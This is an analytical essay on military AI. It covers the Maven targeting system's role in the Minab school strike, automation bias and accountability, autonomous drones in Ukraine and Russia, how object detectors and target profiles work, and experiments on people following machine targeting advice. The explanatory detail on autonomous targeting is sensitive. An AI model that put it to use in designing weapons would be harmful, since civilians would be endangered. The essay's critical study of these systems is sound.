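Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to sort through drone footage with computer vision. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which US forces used throughout the Iran campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer selects a target on the screen, the software identifies the unit best placed to attack it and proposes a route and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders previously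 had to consult.

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. In late 2024 its developers added Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Officers can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti describes a more modest role for Claude, scanning and summarising relevant documents.

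Public accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike are incomplete and partly second-hand. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed bases already on a list. But according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Klare writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

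These accounts are compatible if Maven drew on the old data. The software could have recommended a site, or moved it up a list, because people had classified it as a naval base many years before. In that case Maven helped to select the target but did not create the false label. No public account describes image-recognition software misidentifying the school as a base. Just Security suggests that a tool that took in the DIA's codes without checking them might have given an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is a danger in a system that combines many sources on one screen, because an officer may assume that a target shown there has already been checked against all of them.

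David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but this does little to establish how much Maven influenced it, because an officer who approves a recommendation has made the final decision whether they spent an hour checking it independently or approved it after ten seconds.

### Three explanations of the error

Officials have given journalists three main explanations since March.

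| Date | Explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | Human error, which new technology was unlikely to have caused; analysts missed or failed to record the school | New York Times, cited by Klare; Albergotti |
| July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that target data was severely out of date | Cohen |
| September | Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI; some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag the old data | Bloomberg, summarised by Erfan |

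Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

All three explanations can be largely true, because they concern different steps. People failed to correct the database between about 2016 and 2026. Commanders then approved targets despite warnings about the database's age, and some of their staff counted on Maven to find any remaining problems. Relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human error, so the "human error" and "over-reliance on AI" explanations overlap.

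The March account needs some correction, though. If the databases contained warnings, Albergotti's conclusion that reviewers had little reason to doubt the data would hold only for staff who never saw the warnings. Officials who said in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error may have considered only whether software created the false label. The later accounts raise another possibility, that people checked less because they had the software.

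Palantir's statement is also compatible with the September account. If the company was not responsible for finding defects in the intelligence, and some CENTCOM staff thought its product would find them, then nobody was doing that job. The Patriot crew in 2003 followed a false alarm. The staff in this account showed the less familiar kind of automation bias, taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all was well. Bloomberg's sources do not establish how many people made this assumption, or whether the officers who approved the strike did.

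Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and a simple internet search might have prevented the disaster. This is plausible if someone has set up the system to search for schools near every proposed target. But US forces already had Maven on 28 February, and it did not flag the problem. Software that could find such an error protects people only if someone assigns it that task and tests how well it performs.

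### The pace of the campaign and the missing reviewers

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Even a very accurate target list will contain mistakes when it is this long. If 99.9 percent of the labels were correct, about one label would be wrong among 1,000 targets and 13 among 13,000. The White House claimed that every target was legitimate, but journalists documented damage to civilian facilities besides the school.

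According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Maven let staff do in minutes work that had taken hours, and an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left them far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than for the air defence crews, who had a minute or two, because the school was a fixed building that American staff had had years to look at. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. A headquarters planning a major war could probably have found that time, at least for buildings whose data it knew to be old.

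The Pentagon had lost many of the people who might have done this work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the Pentagon program for reducing civilian harm that began in 2022. It called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and to analyse the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. According to Bloomberg figures cited by Erfan, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

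Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. The evidence for Minab is more mixed. According to Bryant, the cuts stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating the no-strike lists, which removed one way of correcting the entry. But the building had already been a school for several years when the program began, and nobody corrected the entry while the program was running. Even the original team of ten at CENTCOM would have had about 100 first-day targets each. Still, the cuts made it less likely that someone would look at the site with civilians in mind, and a person who did so would have had a good chance of noticing a playground.

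### Changes to Maven and to targeting procedures

Erfan reports that after the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to "re-review underlying intelligence". These look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats the update as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The update shows that Palantir could offer such a check, but a firm may improve a product after an accident without having been at fault. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM has also tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence.

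According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want to go further by automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. This would probably have flagged the school in Minab, which had been online for years. It would be less useful for a newly opened clinic or a school in an unmapped village, and a missing listing should never count as evidence that a building is military.

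Connecting the existing databases may be just as important, and it doesn't require much AI. An analyst recognised the school in 2019. If the tool the analyst used had sent an alert to whoever maintained the building's entry in MIDB, the United States could have corrected the label nearly seven years before the war. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the target data system had long-standing deficiencies.

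A new software check could also make staff defer more to the software. Some reportedly assumed that Maven checked for stale data when it didn't. Now that it does, they have better reason to assume so and may check less themselves. The effect on the safety of strikes will depend on how many errors the new functions miss and whether staff know which kinds they miss. Neither CENTCOM nor Palantir has published figures on missed errors.

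### Negligence, recklessness and intent

The school was not a military objective, so attacking it violated the rule of distinction on its face. But Just Security notes that the United States considers the rule satisfied if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. It is hard to argue that such a belief was reasonable, because staff could have learned that the target was a school from commercial satellite images, business listings or their own government's records.

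The failure to verify the target may be a separate violation. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty to verify with the use of data that was years out of date for a fixed site that American satellites could observe freely. Officers had a chance to stop if they knew the result of the first hit before launching the later missiles. If those missiles were already on their way, the planners had left no opportunity to reconsider.

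Violating the law of war is not always a war crime. Just Security's analysis relies on the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts much of its substance as customary law. Under the statute, a person must normally have acted with intent and knowledge, and the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intentionally directing an attack at them. An officer who sincerely believed that the building was a barracks would not have committed that crime, even if the belief was careless. Just Security considers a more realistic charge to be dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law that can be based on negligence. Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which may be difficult when analysts, database managers and commanders each contributed to it over about a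 decade.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, and not collateral damage from an attack on the base. That finding means the Americans aimed at the building, but not necessarily that they knew it was a school. The mission considered the strike indiscriminate, despite its precision, because the attackers had not verified what they were aiming at. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as calling this failure "beyond mere negligence" and reports its conclusion that the United States had acted recklessly.

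Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the mission and Just Security differ mainly over whether that is enough for a war crime. An officer who never saw the warnings that CNN reported was at most negligent, but a commander who read that the data on Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway to save time, knew that some of the targets might no longer be military. The warnings were about old data, though, and nobody has reported that any commander was told about a school. Under the stricter standard that Just Security applies, such a general warning would probably not be enough for a conviction.

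The mission's report is not legally binding, though courts could eventually use its findings. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as AP reports them, addressed the evidence about the school.

### The unpublished investigation

The military knew early on that it was probably responsible. A battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, has three stages. According to Cohen, staff completed the first two within a week and found that the United States had carried out the attack. DIA analysts would normally go through all the relevant images and intelligence in the third stage. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

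They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough inquiry. The sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigation had learned from its interviews. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not use these findings to avoid the same mistake.

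The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. The US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and explain what had happened. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said only in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile. Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

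Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the 3 November elections, although the document had been almost finished for months. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes reported Petraeus's remarks.

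## Drones that recognise targets by themselves

The American label on the school in Minab was years old when the missiles struck. An autonomous weapon uses current information because it labels its target seconds before striking, but it can only use what its sensors can measure, and no person checks the label first. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, both armies are using software for more of this labelling.

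### From a pressure plate to a neural network

A 2019 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, used landmines to illustrate target profiles, which are the patterns that trigger autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine's profile might be a weight of more than 10 kg. The mine needs only a spring to sense a target and check it against this profile, and a foot that compresses the spring far enough sets off the explosive. An anti-vehicle mine needs more weight, such as 150 kg.

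The people who lay an anti-personnel mine want it to hit enemy soldiers, but a six-year-old, who weighs about 20 kg, can be heavy enough to set it off. The mine's target profile, in this case a minimum weight, only approximates the people it was meant to hit, and the mine responds in the same way to everything that fits the profile.

| Weapon | What it senses | Intended target | What else may fit |
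|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Weight above about 10 kg | Enemy soldiers | Children, livestock, any vehicle |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Weight above about 150 kg | Military vehicles | Tractors, buses |
| Some anti-armour munitions | Heat and shape | Armoured vehicles | Other vehicles with hot engines |
| Torpedo tuned to individual ships | Sound | Particular enemy ships | Very little |
| Drone with an object detector | Patterns in camera images | The class its developers chose | Anything whose image scores as that class |

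A narrow profile spares more bystanders but misses more targets, which is the same trade-off as setting a threshold. The result also depends on what else is nearby. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and 40 civilian cars, such a weapon would have about a one-in-five chance of hitting a military vehicle if it attacked the first engine it found.

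An object detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images. It takes each camera frame as a grid of numbers and outputs boxes around parts of the picture, each with a class and a score, such as "vehicle, 0.87". The program discards boxes that score below a threshold and follows the others from frame to frame. An autonomous weapon then steers towards an object whose box fits its instructions. The target profile combines the class, the threshold and any limits on place and time.

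A commander can predict that a cow will set off a pressure plate. Article 36 warns that people may be unable to tell which features a trained network relies on, and that the objects it wrongly matches may not look like targets to a human. A network could therefore make far fewer mistakes than a pressure plate, but those mistakes could be harder for the commander to predict.

### What a detector does not measure

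A box labelled "person, 0.95" means that part of the image closely resembles pictures that people had labelled "person". The label is correct for a rifleman, a medic, a farmer and a prisoner, so training on more pictures labelled "person" will not help the detector tell them apart. Adding a class for "person with a rifle" would only partly help, because it would include a civilian guarding his sheep and leave out an unarmed soldier directing artillery fire, who is a lawful target.

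Developers could also train a detector to recognise surrender and injury. The ICRC doubts this would be reliable, because a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder his. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help. Even in clear cases, such as raised hands beside a dropped rifle, the camera needs a good enough view.

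Suppose a drone's camera has 1,080 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 40 degrees. A man standing 1 km away fills about three rows. At 100 metres he fills about 27, and his raised hand fills about three. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 100 metres in less than four seconds. A stronger lens would help. A human pilot watching the same video would have the same few seconds, but may have seen the man throw away his rifle a minute earlier or heard about it over the radio.

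Recognising an object sometimes comes close to settling whether it is a lawful target. A weapon that searches for the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, the ICRC notes, and a submarine remains a military objective whatever it is doing. Utility trucks are much harder, because even a perfect truck detector would not show whether a truck was a military objective. Soldiers and fleeing civilians may use the same model, and a truck that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective only while that use lasts.

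### Drones that finish an attack a pilot began

Most of the AI in Ukraine's drones only completes an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had picked up signs of an enemy drone team in some abandoned warehouses, and Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from reaching them. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They checked the camera image and a digital map, agreed on the building and switched to automatic attack. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but kept tracking the building, hit an outside wall and exploded. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

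NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called Underdog that gives other makers' drones a similar ability. The pilot flies to the area, puts a cursor over an object on the screen and selects "pixel lock", and the software steers the drone into it. In a field exercise, a drone repeatedly caught up with a moving car over half an hour. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, no trees or power lines in the way, and only one vehicle. At one point, the test pilot briefly had the option of locking on to the van he was sitting in. The module follows whatever the pilot marks, so whether it attacks the right target depends on the pilot's judgement.

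Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, but it does mean the last human decision comes earlier. NORDA's early modules could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 100 km/h, that lengthens the automatic part of the flight from about 14 seconds to 72. If the link fails during that time, nobody can call off the attack when a cyclist rides up or a soldier comes out with his hands raised. Armies accept this because the alternative is often a crashed drone. Automating navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025.

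Makers have several reasons for leaving the choice of target to a person. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Schmidt has stressed human oversight, which many technologists consider necessary for accountability and for keeping attacks within the law. Technicians in Ukraine also told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This last reason will weaken as the software improves, and the ban may not last, because officials have discussed with defence companies whether to relax it. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA who writes its attack software, is uneasy about where this leads and said, "I think we created the monster."

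It is also becoming harder to say who chose the target. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an article for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiastic user who says that you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A pilot who approves the square without being able to make out what is in it makes the final decision but relies on the software for the label. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that "select" is ambiguous even in the official definitions. It can mean choosing a category, such as enemy vehicles, or finding a particular vehicle in that category. In the autonomous weapons that most concern him, people choose the category and the machine finds the particular target.

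### Reports of weapons that selected targets unaided

The best-known early claim comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya, which reported in March 2021 that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a person by itself or killed anyone, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The ICRC cites the report only among its sources on growing military interest in such weapons.

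In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets without human help. A year later, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten of his company's quadcopters had already flown to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the quadcopters had no video feed or other link, and he said that "everything it sees will be killed". The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

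Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed, which seems right because the account comes from a man who sells drones and, according to the article, wants Ukraine's rules to change. The drones sent back no pictures, so somebody must have established the deaths in another way. If the account is accurate, the target profile was little more than an area on a map. A medic or a wounded man in that area would have fitted it as well as a machine gunner did, and no operator would have seen a soldier trying to surrender.

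The evidence for a Russian strike on 6 July 2026 is stronger. A small winged drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to pick out a final target, such as a propane tank. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from these attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

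The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The code is more important evidence, because the investigators say it lists the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. Some of this evidence comes from other drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. It is reasonable to infer that this drone carried the same software, but the inference relies on investigators from a country at war with Russia. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous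 system killing civilians.

The drone's target recognition may have worked. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. If it had worked as designed, it would have flown into a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, which could easily have killed more people. "Propane tank" is another coarse category, since it does not distinguish military fuel from civilian fuel. A person had also chosen the petrol station before the drone took off.

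Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules.*, presents Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia as killings by the same kind of machine. In both cases, software was reportedly meant to find the final target. But only the Bakhmut drones reportedly searched for people, and that case is less well documented.

| Drone | Who picked the particular target | Could a person stop the attack? |
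|---|---|---|
| NORDA's Underdog | The pilot, on screen | Yes, while the link lasted |
| Bumblebee at Borysivka | The pilot and navigator | No, after the link failed |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, as reported | Software, near a petrol station that an operator had picked | No |
| "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut, as reported | Software, within an area that people had picked | No |

More such weapons are in development. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza found no reports of deaths from them. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, published with the Ukrainian research group Molfar, describes Russian drones and cruise missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing in after they lose their link. It also says that Ukrainian intelligence has reported some that can search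 for and choose targets. Part of this technology was already in use in the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground, but only to find their way to a place that people had selected.

### How accurate the recognition is

Few accuracy figures are public. According to figures published in 2024, Maven's image recognition was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, while human analysts were right 84 percent of the time. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current software, but nobody seems to have published a newer comparable test.

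CSIS reported in 2025 that the range at which drones in Ukraine could recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. These figures do not show how accurately the drones identify targets. A single percentage of correct identifications would not be enough to judge the danger to civilians either, because that danger depends on how often a drone labels a family car a tank. Missing four tanks in ten is a different kind of error, which makes the drone less useful to the army that launched it.

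The enemy also tries to make recognition fail. CSIS says software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but needs constant new data from the battlefield to keep doing so. Both armies now cover vehicles with nets and welded cages to stop drones, and a detector trained on pictures of bare tanks may not recognise a tank inside a cage. For reasons like these, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, when nobody is trying to deceive them.

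### Where machines have the advantage

Captain Rogers on the Vincennes and the Patriot crew in Kuwait fired because they thought they were about to die. The best case for machine recognition starts from the fact that a drone has no life to protect. Its developers can require a very high recognition score before it fires, even if holding fire means losing the drone. Software also does not get tired or bored, or seek revenge. CSIS makes a similar point about fatigue, stress and differences in skill among soldiers at the front. A more precise weapon may also need a smaller explosive charge, which would spare people nearby.

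But this restraint has to be programmed, and an army under pressure may not want it. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the Bakhmut drones had no fear either, but they were instructed to kill everything. Many cheap drones also can't wait long, because their batteries give them only a few minutes to find a target. And when thousands of drones run the same software, they can all make the same mistakes. An update can correct an error in all of them at once, but until someone notices the error, every drone may repeat it.

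The argument is most convincing where an object's shape, speed or signal nearly settles whether it is a lawful target and few other things fit the profile. Armies already use autonomous weapons mainly in such settings. The ICRC lists missiles, radars and warships as the usual targets, generally in places without civilians, and says that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons and can intervene. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, has been in service since 1980. Kokhanovskyy's next product, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, could be another good use if it attacks only incoming drones. Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft, so even air defence needs tight profiles and working identification equipment.

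A stretch of front line that civilians have left is less suitable for these drones than it might seem. The absence of civilians removes one kind of false positive, but soldiers there are more likely to be wounded or trying to surrender than almost anywhere else. A detector could correctly label every one of those soldiers "person" without recognising that they are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC warns that an army using swarms of drones that cannot recognise such people may break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

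## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

Investigations of real strikes rarely show how often people reject a machine's wrong labels, because nobody knows what an officer would have decided without the machine. Experimenters can find out what people would decide on their own by asking for their answer first, then giving them the machine's advice and letting them answer again. The experimenters also know the right answer, so they can tell useful corrections from harmful ones.

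### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 undergraduates and then 423 Americans online, using a simulated armed drone. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

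Each participant completed 12 trials. In each trial, eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify from memory which symbol it had carried. Next, a robot gave its opinion. When it introduced itself, the robot had said it could process images but might make mistakes. In fact it could not process images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether the participant was right or wrong. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, without learning the correct answer.

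| | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Second answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall in accuracy from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, but the fall applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Across all 12 trials, final accuracy was roughly 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online group, and both groups would have done better with no adviser.

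The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a box that gave its advice as text. A plain label on a screen may therefore be nearly as persuasive as a lifelike machine.

Participants showed some discernment and were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it. Participants were also less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so advice to attack influenced them less than advice to hold fire.

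Changing an answer may have been reasonable. The picture no longer contained any evidence, so participants could only weigh an uncertain memory against the robot's opinion. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Suppose that a woman expects to be right 60 percent of the time and expects the robot to be right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 27 percent. Given her beliefs, she should switch, but she is wrong to believe that the robot is any good at the task.

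Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have become suspicious of a robot that admitted it could be wrong and disagreed with them in six of 12 trials. But two observers who were right 70 and 90 percent of the time would disagree in about four trials out of 12, so six disagreements were not clear evidence that the robot was unreliable.

The researchers say they did not intend the task to resemble real target identification. It is more like the task of a sailor on the Vincennes trying to recall a transponder code than that of a drone crew that can still see the video.

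### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues gave people something they could check. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point online and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

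The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public in 9.0 percent. A regression later in the paper gives higher figures, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, mainly because it excludes trials in which the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone.

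| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Its figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often wrong advice will mislead a reviewer. They still understate how many errors would get past the reviewer, because a participant who had independently made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change their answer.

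A similar problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Cadets who were right from the start had no reason to switch, and the totals suggest that the researchers counted them as rejecting the advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper lists 229 rejections of correct advice. If those rejections came only from cadets who were wrong at first, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly all of those 258 trials, which is unlikely because they scored 77 percent in practice.

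If each group's first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets would have made about 59 mistakes that correct advice could have fixed, and they fixed 29, or half. The public, who scored 52 percent in practice, would have made about 382 such mistakes and fixed 78, or a fifth. These are rough estimates and may be well off, because the real test was harder than practice. But the groups could have differed greatly in how well they used good advice, despite their similar figures of 45 percent. Those figures also don't establish that distrust of AI is more common than excessive trust.

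### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. One supporting result is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets also responded about equally to human and AI advisers, so a general habit of questioning advice may have protected them.

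Skill is another possible explanation. A score of 52 percent on a two-way choice is little better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. A gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, although a practice score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

The groups also differed in other ways. The surveys were three years apart, and in that time many people gained experience of chatbots and their mistakes. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets came from one selective academy, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. Only 45 percent of the cadets invited took part. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give it to a random selection of cadets and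 compare them with the rest.

Even if training did help, it may not help as much in war. Nobody's life was at stake in the experiment, and the cadets' reward was a small course bonus. They were matching the shapes of aircraft to a guide, which is easier than deciding whether a man is a fighter. The experiment measured only whether people followed wrong advice, so it could not show whether they would miss a danger because the software raised no alarm, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike.

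Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found the link between AI knowledge and reliance on AI in the original survey of 9,000 adults. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They suggest that people who know a little about AI become confident in it before they learn its limits.

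These rates count every changed answer, including corrections, so the 25 percent is not a rate of over-reliance. Among people who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased, which is better evidence that knowledge helps. But few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression accounted for the other differences. An introductory course on AI may therefore do little by itself to protect against wrong labels.

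### Soldiers who trusted the machine less, or ignored it

The largest experiment with military personnel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a targeting system and used it to test 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

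Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But the comparison only shows which source they trusted more. It doesn't show how many wrong labels they caught, and they might have approved too many strikes from both sources. Hesitating over a machine's recommendation also isn't necessarily a fault when many bystanders could die. If explanations make soldiers as willing to approve the software's strikes as those of human analysts, that is an improvement only when the software is right.

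The results seem to conflict with the Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. Orders may matter more, since the officers' superiors were pressing them to find targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm too much can cause harm even if no operator has an automation bias. A soldier who would question a recommendation in an experiment might still approve it quickly when the army rewards speed.

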